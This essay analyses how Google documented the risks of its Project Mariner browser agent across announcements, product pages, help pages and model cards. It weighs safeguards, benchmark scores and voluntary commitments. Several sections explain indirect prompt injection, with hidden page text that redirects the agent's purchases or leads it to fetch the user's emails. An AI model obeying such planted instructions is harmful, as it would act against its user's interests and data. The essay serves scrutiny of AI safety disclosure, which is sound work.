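# How Google Disclosed Project Mariner's Risks, from Research Prototype to Paid Feature

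## Project Mariner and the documents that described its risks

Project Mariner was an AI browser agent that carried out tasks on websites by reading pages and clicking, typing and scrolling for its user. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built it on the company's Gemini models. Users could ask it to fill an online grocery cart, plan a trip or collect product reviews, and watch it work. Google announced it in December 2024, opened it to paying subscribers in May 2025 and shut it down in May 2026. Google continued to call it a research prototype while customers were paying for it.

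A chatbot mostly causes harm when a person acts on its bad answer, but an agent can cause harm directly. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) note this about agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 such systems. So it matters what Google told people about Project Mariner's risks, and whether it told them more as more people gained access. The evidence is spread across documents that Google wrote at different times for different readers.

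### How the agent worked

The clearest account of the mechanism is Google's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* (2025), the post with which the company offered developers a model that can operate a graphical interface. Google noted there that versions of this model had been powering Project Mariner, so Mariner ran on the same loop, at least in outline. A sample request in Google's *How to use Project Mariner*, the help page for subscribers, was to book a flight from San Francisco to Singapore for the following Friday. From there the agent goes round like this:

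1. The user's request becomes the goal.
2. The software around the model takes a screenshot of the browser and sends it to the model, along with the goal and a history of recent actions.
3. The model plans. From the image it works out what is on the page and which step comes next, here probably filling in the destination.
4. The model returns an action, such as a click or some text to type, and the software carries it out in the browser.
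5. The software takes a new screenshot and sends it back with the page's address, and the model plans again from there.

The loop ends when the task is complete, when something breaks, when a safety check stops it, or when the user does.

The model proposes actions, and the developer's program carries them out on the web page. *Computer use*, Google's documentation for developers, describes a click as a pair of coordinates on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, which the program converts to a position on the real screen. On a screen of 1,440 by 900 pixels, for example, a click at 450 across and 120 down lands at pixel 648 across and 108 down. Many safeguards apply after the model proposes an action and before the program carries it out. Google's safety system can classify the action as allowed, needing the user's approval, or blocked, and the developer's program has to follow that classification.

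Each trip round the loop also brings in a fresh image of a page that somebody else wrote.

### The three risks

In the October 2025 post, Google named three risks of agents that control computers: intentional misuse by users, unexpected model behavior, and prompt injections and scams on the web.

Misuse occurs when a user directs the agent to do something that the law or a website's owner forbids. Google's examples of harmful actions that developers should be able to stop include compromising a system's security and bypassing CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots.

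Unexpected behavior can happen without a bad actor, when the model misreads the goal or the page and then clicks the wrong button or fills in the wrong form. These mistakes can be harder to fix than a badly written sentence, for example if the agent buys a non-refundable ticket for the wrong Friday.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions for an AI agent in a web page, email or document. It is called indirect because only the user, not the attacker, talks to the agent. Suppose a user asks the agent to copy the ingredients of a pancake recipe into a shopping list, and someone has written in small, pale type at the bottom of the page that AI assistants must also add six jars of gherkins. A person would skim past the line, but it appears in the agent's screenshot along with the real ingredients. The model must then distinguish which words on the screen are information and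 which, if any, are instructions to follow. If it gets this wrong, it adds the gherkins to the list. An attacker could use the same method to request the user's latest emails.

A scam needs no hidden text. A fake shop that somebody built to fool people may fool the agent too.

Google does not always divide these risks the same way. The *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025), published the same day as the post, also lists three risks, but it places prompt injection under intentional misuse and makes the release of sensitive or harmful information the third category.

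### Who could use it, and when

| Date | What Google did | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2024 | Announced Project Mariner | Trusted testers, the people and companies that Google selected, through an experimental Chrome extension |
| 20 May 2025 | Opened it to subscribers | US customers of Google AI Ultra |
| 7 October 2025 | Released the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model in public preview | Developers, through the Gemini API, Google's interface for building on its models; Project Mariner itself stayed with US subscribers |
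| 4 May 2026 | Shut Project Mariner down | Nobody |

Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, first announced Project Mariner in a few paragraphs of *Introducing Gemini 2.0* (Hassabis, 2024), a long post about a new family of models. Google priced the Ultra plan at $249.99 a month, with half off for the first three months, and 9to5Google (2025) reported on launch day that this plan was the way to get the prototype. Thubron (2026), in *Project Mariner is dead, but Google's browser-controlling AI plans are not*, cited Project Mariner's closing date from a notice on Google's landing page and reported that Google had moved the technology into other products.

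The third row differs in kind from the others because in October 2025 Google let developers build their own agents on the same sort of model, rather than letting more people into Project Mariner. The people who used those agents might never read anything Google wrote. Project Mariner itself stayed small. On 1 May 2026, three days before it ended, Google still listed it among the Ultra benefits as "early access, US only".

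### Where a warning can appear

Google could put information about risk in seven kinds of document, and they reach different people.

- An announcement is a dated blog post. Journalists and the curious read it, mostly in the first few days.
- A product page is the shop window, for people deciding whether to try the thing.
- A help page serves people who already have the product, often because they are stuck.
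- The terms and the privacy notice are the legal layer: what the user agrees to, and what Google may do with the user's data. Everybody accepts them and few people read them.
- Developer documentation is for programmers who build on the model. Google rewrites it as the models change.
- A model card is a developer's document on one AI model, giving its uses, limits and safety test results. Researchers, policy staff and corporate buyers are the likely readers.
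- A system card does the same for a whole product, covering the model together with its safeguards.

Google itself does not always distinguish between the last two. Its October 2025 post referred readers to a "System Card", but the document has "Model Card" on its title page.

The distinction matters more for an agent than for a chatbot, because an agent's risks depend so much on the software around the model, including when it pauses for approval, which sites it blocks, and whether the agent or the user types the password. Staufer and colleagues make this point, and they found that only four of the 30 agents they studied had a system card specific to the agent. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use was one of the four, which puts Google ahead of most other developers, but that card covers the model sold to developers, not Project Mariner as subscribers used it. The researchers found no public information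 for 135 of the 240 safety entries in their index (eight for each agent), including 24 of the 40 entries for browser agents.

Some of these documents are hard to date. Announcements have a date at the top, but it can differ between editions. The New Zealand edition of Hassabis's post is dated 12 December 2024, presumably because it was already the next day there. The best pages log their changes. The log for the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that officials first published the page on 21 May 2024 and had updated it by 7 February 2025 to add more companies. Google's product page and help page for Project Mariner have no date.

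A stored copy of such a page proves that the text was online on the day the copy was made. The wording may be months older, but clues in the text can narrow the range. A copy of Google DeepMind's *Project Mariner* product page dates from 2 January 2026. It still has the heading "Coming to the Gemini API", which suggests it was written before 7 October 2025, and it mentions access for Ultra subscribers, which began on 20 May 2025. Google most likely wrote that text between those two dates and did not update it afterwards. The help page is harder to date. The stored copy is from 9 March 2026, and its references to Ultra rule out anything before May 2025, but nothing in it shows whether the first subscribers read the same words. The developer documentation has been updated to cover Gemini 4 models, so that version does not reliably show what a programmer read in October 2025.

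### What Google had promised to publish

Google had made two sets of public promises before it announced Project Mariner. In July 2023 it was one of seven companies that gave voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. The sixth of the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) is to publish a report for every significant new public release of a model "within scope". Each report should include the safety evaluations, any serious limitations that affect proper use, the effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately attack the model. Fortune (2023) observed at the time that the commitments left open who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

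Where the commitments mention particular models, they cover only generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier, for which the text gives GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 as examples. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien call this focus on frontier models notable. The drafters did not settle whether the frontier stays where it was in July 2023 or moves with each new release. A fixed frontier would put almost any leading model of 2025 in scope, while a moving one would cover only a model that beats everything else on the market.

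The second set of commitments dates from May 2024, when 16 companies signed up at the AI Seoul Summit. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists "Google / Google DeepMind" among them. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France. Each also agreed to be open about how it carried out the framework, except where openness would increase the risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society, and to explain what part outsiders play, if any, in assessing its risks. Google DeepMind published a framework, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes version 3.0 of it among twelve such policies.

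Whether these commitments covered a product like Project Mariner is arguable. In the 2023 preamble, the companies accept a duty to make sure their "products" are safe before release and to publish the results of their assessments. The sixth commitment opens with the words "model or system", and under it the companies acknowledge that users should understand the known limitations of the AI systems they use. A subscriber to Project Mariner was certainly using a system. However, the only thing the companies agreed to publish with each release was a report on each new model, and a browser agent that puts new software around an existing model is not a new model. The Seoul text refers to "models or systems" throughout, but its definition restricts both to general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced models.

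The narrower reading is better because it rests on the sentences that contain an actual commitment. It is also close to how Google applied its own framework. In the October 2025 model card, Google declared the computer-use model out of scope for a Frontier Safety Framework assessment, on the grounds that the model could only operate browser and mobile interfaces. So Google had arguably promised to publish reports on the Gemini models underneath Project Mariner, but probably not a separate report on Project Mariner itself. Those promises don't determine what someone letting the agent into their email account would have needed to know.

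### Six questions for every document

A blog post and a privacy notice have little in common, so comparing them takes a fixed set of questions.

1. Which risks does Google name? The three from October 2025 make a usable checklist. A general sentence about building responsibly does not count as naming a risk.
2. Which safeguards does it describe? The main ones for Project Mariner were user confirmation, a pause in which the agent asks the user to approve an action such as a purchase, and take-over mode, a pause in which the user enters a password or card number by hand. A description is worth more if Google also gives the actions that trigger the pause.
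3. Which limits does it admit? A safeguard that always works and one that usually works look identical until somebody writes down the failures.
4. What did it measure? For prompt injection the natural figure is the attack success rate, the share of test attacks that make the system do what the attacker wants. A score for completing web tasks answers another question, and it is the one developers prefer to publish: in the index, nine of the 30 agents had capability scores, while 25 had no published results from internal safety tests.
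5. Who outside Google tested it? Attacks by Google's own specialists are useful and do not count here. Staufer and colleagues found outside testing on record for three agents, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic.
6. What must the user do? An instruction to watch the agent closely is risk information too, since it indicates where the company expects its safeguards to fail.

Staufer and colleagues write "None found" where they could find no public information, and "None" only where they could confirm that something did not exist. Most gaps in Google's documents on Project Mariner fit "None found", because Google may have run a test without publishing the result, and a subscriber would have had no way to tell.

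## December 2024: what the trusted-tester announcement said

The December post, which Hassabis signed with Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has nine sentences on Project Mariner. They appear in five short paragraphs and in a list near the end, under the heading "Building responsibly in the agentic era". They cover what the agent was, its score on one test, two safeguards, one admitted weakness and prompt injection.

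Testers typed a request into a side panel in Chrome and watched the agent work in their own browser, presumably with access to any account they were signed in to.

### The active tab and the final confirmation

Google described two safeguards as facts about the product, and a tester could have checked both quickly. The agent could type, scroll or click only in the active tab, and it asked the user for final confirmation before "certain sensitive actions, like purchasing something".

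MediaPost's *Google Tests Project Mariner, An AI Agent That Can Make Purchases* illustrates the tab limit with the example of a user who has five tabs open, where the agent can act only in the one in front. So it can't work through the user's bank page in the background while the user reads the news. The limit keeps the agent's actions where the user can see them, but the active tab can load any website, and the post doesn't list any sites that Google kept off limits.

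The confirmation step guards against the most obvious harm, an unwanted purchase. MediaPost reported that the agent could fill a shopping basket but that a person had to confirm the purchase. If a malicious recipe page got unwanted items into the basket, a user who read the order before approving it would catch them. But purchasing is the only action Google named as requiring confirmation. The word "certain" implies that the agent took some sensitive actions without pausing, and the post doesn't say whether those included sending an email, deleting a file or submitting a form with the user's home address.

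Data Phoenix's *Google's Project Mariner is an agent that browses the web* reported that the agent needed confirmation before it entered card details, and that Google barred it from accepting cookies or terms of service. According to some other accounts of the launch, the agent could not enter card details at all. The difference matters because the agent still handles the card number after a confirmation, while under a ban the user types it. The bar on accepting terms is sensible because it stops the agent from agreeing to a contract the user has never seen. These restrictions are more precise than anything in Google's post, and it is odd that Google left them out.

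Educative's *What is Google's Project Mariner?*, which drew on the early product page, also described the agent showing its reasoning step by step and asking for clarification when a request was unclear. Educative called this full transparency, which is too generous because the user still has to notice when the plan is wrong.

### "Not always accurate and slow"

The only weakness Google admitted was that the agent was "not always accurate and slow to complete tasks today", and it immediately promised rapid improvement.

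In Google's demonstration video, Jaclyn Konzelmann, a director of product management, asked the agent to find contact details for four outdoor companies. According to Engadget's *Jarvis, Google's web-browsing AI, is now officially known as Project Mariner*, this took close to 12 minutes, and Konzelmann had to word the request carefully, telling the agent to "memorize" and "remember" parts of it. Tom's Guide's *Google reveals Project Mariner* described what looks like the same video as very slick because the agent, though slow, finished without any help.

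*Google’s AI enters its ‘agentic era’* (techyes, 2024), a copy of The Verge's report, describes a Google employee asking the agent to put the vegetables from a recipe into a Safeway cart. The reporter found it slower than doing the job by hand, and the user could do little else in the meantime. Konzelmann said the slowness was "partly technical limitations, partly by design", because at this early stage it helped for users to be able to watch the agent and pause or stop it.

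The post describes slowness purely as a defect that Google will fix. If that explanation is right and slowness also gave users time to step in, a faster agent would be less supervised unless Google added something to replace that time. Someone who read only the post would not have known about this trade-off.

Google gave much less detail about accuracy. Cuthbertson (2024), in *Google’s latest AI will change the way we use the internet forever*, reported Google's admission that the agent was less reliable than a human, but neither he nor Google described an actual mistake. Anthropic, whose similar tool was already in public beta, had been more specific. The Verge's reporter recalled its admission that the tool once broke off a coding demonstration to look at photos of Yellowstone. Prospective users could learn from that example that Anthropic's tool could abandon a task, whereas Google's phrase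 "not always accurate" was too vague to show how its agent might fail. Journalists had little chance of finding a similar example because Google's demonstrations were "heavily on rails", with its staff controlling each interaction.

### An aim and a fact in neighboring sentences

The announcement's passage on prompt injection shifts from an aim to what reads as a present fact. Google said it was "working to ensure the model learns to prioritize user instructions" over instructions that outsiders inject. It then wrote, "This prevents users from being exposed to fraud and phishing attempts" through instructions hidden in emails, documents or websites.

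If the model was still learning to tell the user's instructions from an attacker's, it was not yet preventing the attacks. Google probably meant "this" to refer to the finished skill, so that the sentence explains the purpose of the training. Reporters took it that way. 9to5Google's *Google details Gemini 2.0 Project Astra capabilities, ‘Mariner’ browser agent* describes the agent as "being designed to" identify malicious instructions, and The Verge's reporter wrote that Google "intends" to protect against them. But someone deciding whether to let the agent into their inbox might have taken the present-tense sentence, which addresses their worry, to mean that the protection already worked.

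The aim was reasonable. Developers can train a model on many cases where words on the page conflict with the user's request and reward it for following the user, and OpenAI had published research on the same idea. Such training gives the model a strong tendency to follow the user but doesn't stop every bad instruction, so it matters how often the model fails. Google gave no attack success rate with the announcement; it published measurements of Gemini's resistance to such attacks in 2025.

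Even perfect training against hidden instructions would not prevent much of the "fraud and phishing", because a fake shop can deceive people without hidden text. The only protection the post describes against such sites is the confirmation step, which relies on the user spotting the fake.

Of the three risks Google would list in October 2025, the 2024 post clearly names one, prompt injection. It covers unexpected behavior indirectly, in the line about accuracy and in a mention of research into keeping agents from taking "unintended actions", which Google placed under a different prototype, the voice and camera assistant Project Astra. It does not mention deliberate misuse by the agent's own user. The word "misuse" in the passage on Project Mariner refers to attackers.

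### The reviews that Google described

Google also said it was taking an "exploratory and gradual approach", training for safety in repeated rounds, and working with trusted testers and outside experts. It said it was performing "extensive risk assessments and safety and assurance evaluations", and that the Responsibility and Safety Committee, an internal review group, had helped to identify potential risks. Gemini 2.0 had also helped with red teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its faults, and could now generate tests and training data to fix the faults it found.

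This is a respectable list, but it covers Gemini 2.0 Flash and all the prototypes together, including a coding agent and a video game helper. Google did not tie any particular assessment to Project Mariner or report any results. It did not name the outside experts, give the risks that the committee identified, or mention anything that changed because of a review. Even one line saying, for instance, that the committee had asked for the confirmation step would have shown readers that the process had an effect.

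The reviews may have been careful, but when a company publishes none of its work, outsiders can't tell a careful review from a short meeting. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 67 agents for *The AI Agent Index* and chose not to score the developers, partly because a score might encourage companies to disclose selectively and for show. A score that counted safety statements would have given Google's list as much credit as a published test.

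### 83.5%, and sometimes 90.5%

Google reported the agent's ability with a number: 83.5% on WebVoyager, which the post called a state-of-the-art result.

*WebVoyager* (2024) introduced a browser agent and a test for it. The test consists of tasks on 15 popular live websites, which the agent has to complete from start to finish. The paper also proposed grading the attempts automatically with OpenAI's GPT-4V model, which agreed with human graders 85.3% of the time. The paper's agent completed 59.1% of the tasks, so Project Mariner's score was a big improvement within a year.

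The full set has 643 tasks, according to *WebVoyager*, a score table maintained by the browser-tool vendor Steel.dev. If Google ran all of them, 83.5% means about 537 successes and 106 failures, or about one failure in six. That score is the closest thing to a measurement of the accuracy problem in the announcement. But it doesn't separate harmless failures, such as giving up and reporting back, from harmful ones, such as booking the wrong restaurant, which is what a user would most want to know about the failures.

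The AI Agent Index's *Mariner* entry, from the survey by Casper and colleagues, gives a higher WebVoyager score of 90.5%. It also gives 84% on ScreenSpot, a test of how well a model understands screens. Educative reported the same ScreenSpot score from material on the early product page, so the page may well have carried both WebVoyager scores. Google qualified the 83.5% with the phrase "working as a single agent setup". This suggests that the 90.5% came from a more elaborate arrangement, perhaps with several agents or several attempts at each task, though this is a guess. The 83.5% is the better figure for comparing Project Mariner with a rival, because Google at least attached a condition to it.

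A change of grader can also produce a gap of about seven points. Steel.dev's table lists an agent called Notte at 86.2% by its developer's own count and 79.0% when a language model did the grading. Another developer, Kura, dropped 41 of the 643 tasks as invalid or blocked by logins before calculating its score. *Emergence WebVoyager*, an audit of the benchmark, concluded that ambiguous tasks and differences in how people run the test hinder meaningful comparison. Google's post doesn't mention who graded its run or whether it left any tasks out.

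The record didn't last. In a June 2026 copy of Steel.dev's table, Project Mariner is twelfth, and OpenAI's Operator, a rival browser agent, has 87%.

No attacker takes part in WebVoyager. An agent could score 100% on it and still obey every hidden instruction it met.

### The entry in the 2024 AI Agent Index

Casper and colleagues recorded the state of the field on 31 December 2024, less than three weeks after the announcement. Project Mariner did not meet their ordinary criteria because Google had not deployed it. They included it at their discretion, along with a few other systems that leading companies had announced but not released. They filled in 33 fields for each system from public information, writing "None" or "Unknown" where no information was available. They also sent drafts to the developers for correction, and 36% replied.

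Some of the fields on safety do not match what Google had already made public.

| Field | Entry for Project Mariner | What was public in December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Controls and guardrails | Unknown | The active-tab limit and confirmation before purchases |
| Monitoring and shutdown | Unknown | Konzelmann's statement that users could pause or stop the agent |
| Restrictions on customers | Behind a waitlist | The same, with access only in the US |
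| Safety evaluations by the developer | None | Google's statement that it was performing them, with no results |
| External red teaming | None | Google's statement that it was working with outside experts, with no names or findings |

The "Unknown" entry for guardrails is wrong. The announcement included both safeguards, and 9to5Google repeated them in its launch coverage. The shutdown entry is more debatable, since the researchers were asking about ways to shut down a system that behaves harmfully, and a user's stop button is only a modest version of that. Casper and colleagues acknowledged that mistakes may have occurred among more than 2,200 fields despite their checks, and the guardrails entry looks like one.

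The two entries of "None" are more accurate, if "None" is taken to mean no information. Google said that it had run evaluations, so "conducted, results unpublished" would have been more exact. A researcher who missed two safeguards could also have missed a test report, so the entry alone does not prove that Google published none. But the announcement contains no safety results either, so it is fairly safe to conclude that Google released none for Project Mariner at launch.

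That was normal at the time. Only five of the 67 systems had public information on internal safety evaluations, six had any on external ones, and 13 had a published safety policy. But Casper and colleagues noted that most of the systems with formal, public safety testing came from a few large companies. They gave Google DeepMind as an example, so it knew how to publish such tests.

### How much a small tester program needs

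Google arguably published enough. Tom's Guide described a small group of users "on a very tight leash". Google chose them and could write to them directly, so it may have told them much more than it put in the public post. The prototype was also changing, and an attack rate from early December could have been out of date by February. Finding risks is a large part of a tester's job. In a May 2025 post, *Our vision for building a universal AI assistant*, Google said it had spent the months since launch working closely with testers to gather feedback and improve the prototype.

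The worry about stale numbers applies equally to the 83.5% capability score, though, and Google published that. If the agent was settled enough for that score, it was settled enough for a rough figure on prompt injection, or for a sentence explaining that Google had none yet. The post also invited readers to join a waitlist, and they had to decide whether to do so from what Google had made public.

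Project Mariner could also affect people who weren't testing it, since an agent that reads a tester's inbox also reads messages from people who never joined a waitlist. Google said it was beginning conversations with "the web ecosystem", which presumably meant website owners. It said nothing specific about how Project Mariner would handle users' own data, although the same list mentioned privacy controls for Project Astra. BGR noticed this at the time and asked Google to explain how it protected the data that reached its servers.

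A prototype with a small group of testers probably doesn't need a full system card, but it does need an accurate account of what works now. Google's account fell short, and one more paragraph would have fixed it. Google could have listed the actions that triggered a confirmation, said where the contents of the screen went, and written that the training was meant to reduce fraud, not that it "prevents" fraud.

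## May 2025: what Google said when paying subscribers got access

Google relaunched Project Mariner on 20 May 2025 at I/O, its annual developer conference. Subscribers got an agent that worked quite differently from the one trusted testers had used since December, and some of the December safeguards no longer suited it.

### From the user's tab to Google's machines

The December version took over the tester's own Chrome window. About a week after the conference, Konzelmann told the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, in an interview titled *Google I/O Afterparty*, why Google had dropped that design. Testers enjoyed watching the agent click and scroll, and then asked, "Can I please use my browser again?"

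Google moved Mariner's work to virtual machines, which are simulated computers in its data centers, with their own browsers. The subscriber types a task into a web page, and the agent carries it out in the background. A companion Chrome extension remains, and Konzelmann said it could see all the tabs the user had open. The user can pick a tab with a chicken recipe, for example, and the agent opens the same site on the virtual machine and adds the ingredients to an Instacart cart.

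This made the active-tab limit obsolete, because the agent now acted in a browser the user didn't have open. Google instead offered a live view with buttons to pause the agent or take over, but users had to open it to see what the agent was doing.

The move to virtual machines probably reduced some risks. An agent in someone's own browser can presumably use every account they are signed in to, while a browser on a virtual machine presumably starts with none, so the agent can reach the user's bank only if the user signs in to it there. Malicious pages also load on Google's computer instead of the user's laptop. However, once the user has signed in to an email account on the virtual machine, a hidden instruction can make the agent misuse that account just as easily as in the user's own browser.

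### Ten tasks, one supervisor

Google's help page said the new version could work on up to ten tasks at once, "subject to available capacity." Konzelmann described coming back from an errand, giving the agent three jobs, and going back to the document she was writing. She liked that she no longer had to think about them.

In December, Konzelmann had said that the agent was slow partly by design, so that people could watch it and step in. By May, Google was promoting the fact that users didn't have to watch. Konzelmann said users had found the full history of a task too long and wanted a summary, so that they could "verify what it did at the end of the task".

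Checking at the end works well for research, since the user can throw away a bad list of hotels, but it is too late for a non-refundable booking, where the user depends on the agent stopping to ask. The agent still asked for permission frequently in June, according to TestingCatalog's *Google expands Project Mariner access to more Ultra subscribers* (2025), and showed a confirmation dialog whenever it tried to reach personal information or sensitive content. Some users complained that it needed a fair amount of oversight even for a basic Google search. This was more cautious than Google's December announcement implied, which named only purchases as a trigger for confirmation.

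But a confirmation is less useful when the user hasn't seen what led up to it. A December tester who approved a grocery order had watched the cart fill. A subscriber with ten tasks might come back to several paused ones, listed under "Needs attention", and approve three purchases in a row without knowing how the agent arrived at any of them. Frequent requests make this worse, because people who approve dozens of harmless actions tend to stop reading the requests.

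The December benchmark score gives a rough idea of how many failures somebody had to catch. If the agent completes 83.5% of tasks, a batch of ten contains 1.65 failures on average. If failures are independent, the chance that all ten tasks succeed is 0.835 to the tenth power, or about 16%. The May version was probably better, since Konzelmann spoke of "really big gains" since December, but Google published no new score in its launch posts. Even at 95% per task, on the same assumption, about four batches in ten would include at least one failure.

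### Teach and repeat

Google's chief executive introduced a method called "teach and repeat" in his keynote, published in edited form as *Google I/O 2025* (Pichai, 2025). The user shows the agent a task once, and the agent learns plans for similar tasks.

According to Google's help page, the user shares a window through the Chrome extension and performs the task while explaining it aloud. The agent turns the recording into a written list of steps, which the user can edit before launching the task on the virtual machines. After a successful run, the user can save the task and run it again later, changing the order of the steps or a detail such as a link.

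This gives the user more control than an ordinary task in one respect, because they can correct the plan before the agent acts on it. But the plan can become outdated as websites change. Suppose someone teaches the agent to reorder printer ink, and three months later the shop has sold out and the top result is a similar cartridge from an unfamiliar seller. The steps still look right, and a user who checked them carefully the first time will probably skim them now, especially as Google DeepMind's product page promoted repeat runs that need "minimal input". Confirmation before purchase is therefore particularly important for taught tasks, but Google did not explain in its launch posts whether they would still trigger it.

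### What the launch posts told readers about risk

Google mentioned Project Mariner in at least five texts on 20 and 21 May: the keynote, the post introducing the Ultra subscription, a post on plans for a universal AI assistant, the *Gemini 2.5* post on Google's models, and *100 things we announced at I/O* (2025), a list published on 21 May.

| Text | What Google said about Project Mariner's abilities | What Google said about risk |
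|---|---|---|
| Pichai's keynote | It can multitask and learn a task from one demonstration | Agents act "on your behalf and under your control"; no risk named |
| Google's Ultra post | It helps manage up to ten tasks, "from research to bookings and purchases" | Nothing |
| Google's universal assistant post | It can look things up, make bookings and buy things | A general statement on safety, in the part about Project Astra |
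| Google's Gemini 2.5 post | Its computer-use abilities are coming to developers | Indirect prompt injection, as a threat to Gemini models |
| Google's list of 100 announcements | Its abilities are coming to Search and to developers | The same claim about Gemini 2.5's security, in a separate item |

In these texts, Google did not name any risk of Project Mariner itself, describe the confirmation step or repeat its December admission that the agent was not always accurate. The December announcement had included all three, so Google's announcements contained less risk information when paying subscribers got access than when only testers had it.

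Google also did not mention the virtual machines in any of the five. A reader who remembered the active-tab limit from December could not have learned from them that it no longer applied. Reporters seem to have missed the change too. Android Authority's *You can finally try Google's AI tool that controls your Chrome browser* (2025) still described an agent that could move the user's mouse cursor.

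The Gemini 2.5 post comes closest to a warning. Google described computer use in one paragraph and, in the next, defined indirect prompt injection and said that Gemini's protection against it had increased significantly, but it did not connect the two. A developer might have made the connection, but a subscriber had little reason to read a post about models. It is unclear how far the improvement applied to Project Mariner, which according to Konzelmann ran on "an action-tuned model on a recent version of Gemini". Extra training in how to click and type could make a model more or less resistant to attacks.

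In the universal assistant post, Google wrote that safety and responsibility were central "through every step of this process", and cited a large research project on the ethics of AI assistants that it had "recently" conducted. This is presumably the work that *The ethics of advanced AI assistants* (Gabriel and Manzini, 2024) presented on 19 April 2024. Konzelmann said her team began exploring agents shortly after the I/O conference in May 2024. The study may well have influenced the product's design, but it can't have assessed the product itself, because it came out before the team started work.

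In the Gemini 2.5 post, Google also explained that it was holding back Deep Think, a reasoning mode for difficult mathematics and coding, to run more safety evaluations and hear from more experts, and that trusted testers would get it first. There is a fair defense of treating Project Mariner differently. It had already spent five months with testers, and frontier safety evaluations look for severe dangers, such as help with weapons, that a browser agent may not increase much. Still, the post gave readers no comparable explanation about an agent that could shop for them.

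### When subscribers actually got access

Google wrote on 20 May that the updated Project Mariner "is available" to Ultra subscribers in the US. In the Ultra post, Google gave later dates for some other benefits, such as "starting tomorrow" for Gemini in Chrome, but not for Project Mariner, so a buyer would have expected to use it immediately. Android Authority told readers they could try it "right now".

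The rollout seems to have taken longer. TestingCatalog posted on 9 June, twenty days after the launch, that Project Mariner was "being rolled out" to subscribers, and its article described Google as continuing to extend access. The article is not fully reliable. It refers to "select countries and regions" when Google had announced only the US, and it describes the agent as working in the user's active tabs, which fits the December version better. But an outlet that follows new Google features would likely notice whether access was still expanding.

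Google most likely opened Project Mariner to subscribers on 20 May, and some of them got it in June, so some customers may have paid for part of a month without the agent. A staged rollout is also a sensible precaution, since it lets a company catch problems while few people are affected. If Google had said it was doing this, the launch posts would have contained at least one safety measure.

### The product page

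Someone deciding whether to use the agent would more likely have visited the product page than read a keynote. In the copy of the page from 2 January 2026, Google DeepMind explained that the agent worked in browsers on virtual machines, and that users could prompt it at any time, stop it, or take over.

The section headed "Safety" has much less detail. It contains one sentence, under the heading "Building responsibly in the agentic era", which Google also used in the December announcement. In it, Google recognizes its responsibility and says it will "aim to prioritize safety and security in all our efforts". The sentence could apply to almost any product, and it doesn't mention any risk, safeguard or limit.

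The three examples higher up the page needed more than that. In one, the agent uses a résumé to find jobs. In another, it finds a furniture order in the user's inbox and goes to Taskrabbit to look for someone to assemble it. In the last, it searches Google Drive for a family recipe and adds the missing ingredients to an Instacart cart. All three involve personal documents, and the furniture example combines the conditions that make prompt injection dangerous. Strangers can put text in an inbox, the inbox contains private information, and the agent then carries what it has read to another website. The page should have included a sentence beside that example on what stops a malicious email from redirecting the agent.

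Educative's undated summary, which drew on an earlier version of the page, lists the active-tab limit, confirmation before sensitive actions and the 83.5% score. These details are missing from the January 2026 copy, and there is no dated copy in between to show when Google removed them. Google most likely did so at the relaunch, because the virtual machines made the active-tab limit untrue and it had to rewrite the page anyway. Google was therefore right to drop the limit, but it should have kept the confirmation step, because the agent still asked for confirmation in June and Google's help page still described the step in March 2026.

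The page also still described the Gemini API version as upcoming almost three months after Google had released it. Companies usually update a page quickly when they have something new to sell, so if Google had not revised this one for a product launch, it was probably not revising it for new information about risk.

### A research prototype at $249.99 a month

The label "research prototype" may excuse thin documentation even for a paid product, depending on what one thinks the label is for.

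In Google's defense, it had replaced the agent's whole setup within five months, so a detailed safety document from December would have been out of date by summer. The "research prototype" label is also a warning. When Sonya Huang, who conducted the Sequoia interview, compared computer use to the early AI videos in which Will Smith's spaghetti keeps disappearing, Konzelmann accepted the comparison and said, "There's a reason we launched this as a research prototype".

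Most subscribers were probably not paying for Project Mariner in particular. According to 9to5Google's *Google announces ‘AI Pro’ and new $250/month ‘Ultra’ subscription* (2025), the plan's 30 terabytes of storage otherwise cost $149.99 a month, and its YouTube Premium membership $13.99. Together that is $163.98, which leaves about $86 of the monthly price for all the AI features, and TestingCatalog considered the video tools a bigger attraction than Project Mariner. Anyone who did want the agent, though, had to buy the whole plan.

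The label had some practical effect for business customers. On 26 June, Google (2025) introduced a version of Ultra for companies that use its Workspace office software, and usefully warned them that the Workspace terms of service did not cover Project Mariner, which had its own privacy policy. By March 2026, the help page limited the agent to personal accounts.

The case against Google is based on who the users were. Google had picked the testers, and Konzelmann said her team talked with them regularly about what worked. From May 2025, any adult in the US could become a user for $249.99 without talking to anyone at Google, so public documents had to replace those conversations. Google also advertised bookings and purchases, and a mistaken purchase costs the buyer the same whether or not the software is a prototype. Google was still offering "early access" in the agent's last week, almost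 a year later, so the label did not mark a brief stage.

In an update on its responsible AI work, Google (2026) wrote that it evaluates "a wide array of risks" before launching a model or product, and that experts review its AI launches. If it did this for Project Mariner in May 2025, it could have summarized its findings in a paragraph. If it exempted research prototypes from these checks, customers had even more need to know that.

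The label is a fair excuse for an unreliable agent, and perhaps for not publishing figures that would soon be out of date. It doesn't excuse leaving out the confirmation step, which Google had described publicly in December and which customers were running into in June. The same people would have needed this information even if access had been free, because Google no longer chose its users or spoke to them.

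## The prompt-injection tests published by May 2025

Google had measurements to support its claim that Gemini 2.5 was its "most secure model family to date". On 20 May 2025, the day Project Mariner opened to subscribers, *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (Google DeepMind, 2025) repeated the claim and announced a long paper with attack success rates. Few developers of agents published anything similar. But Google had run the tests on its models, and subscribers needed to know how far the results applied to an agent that reads email and shops in a browser.

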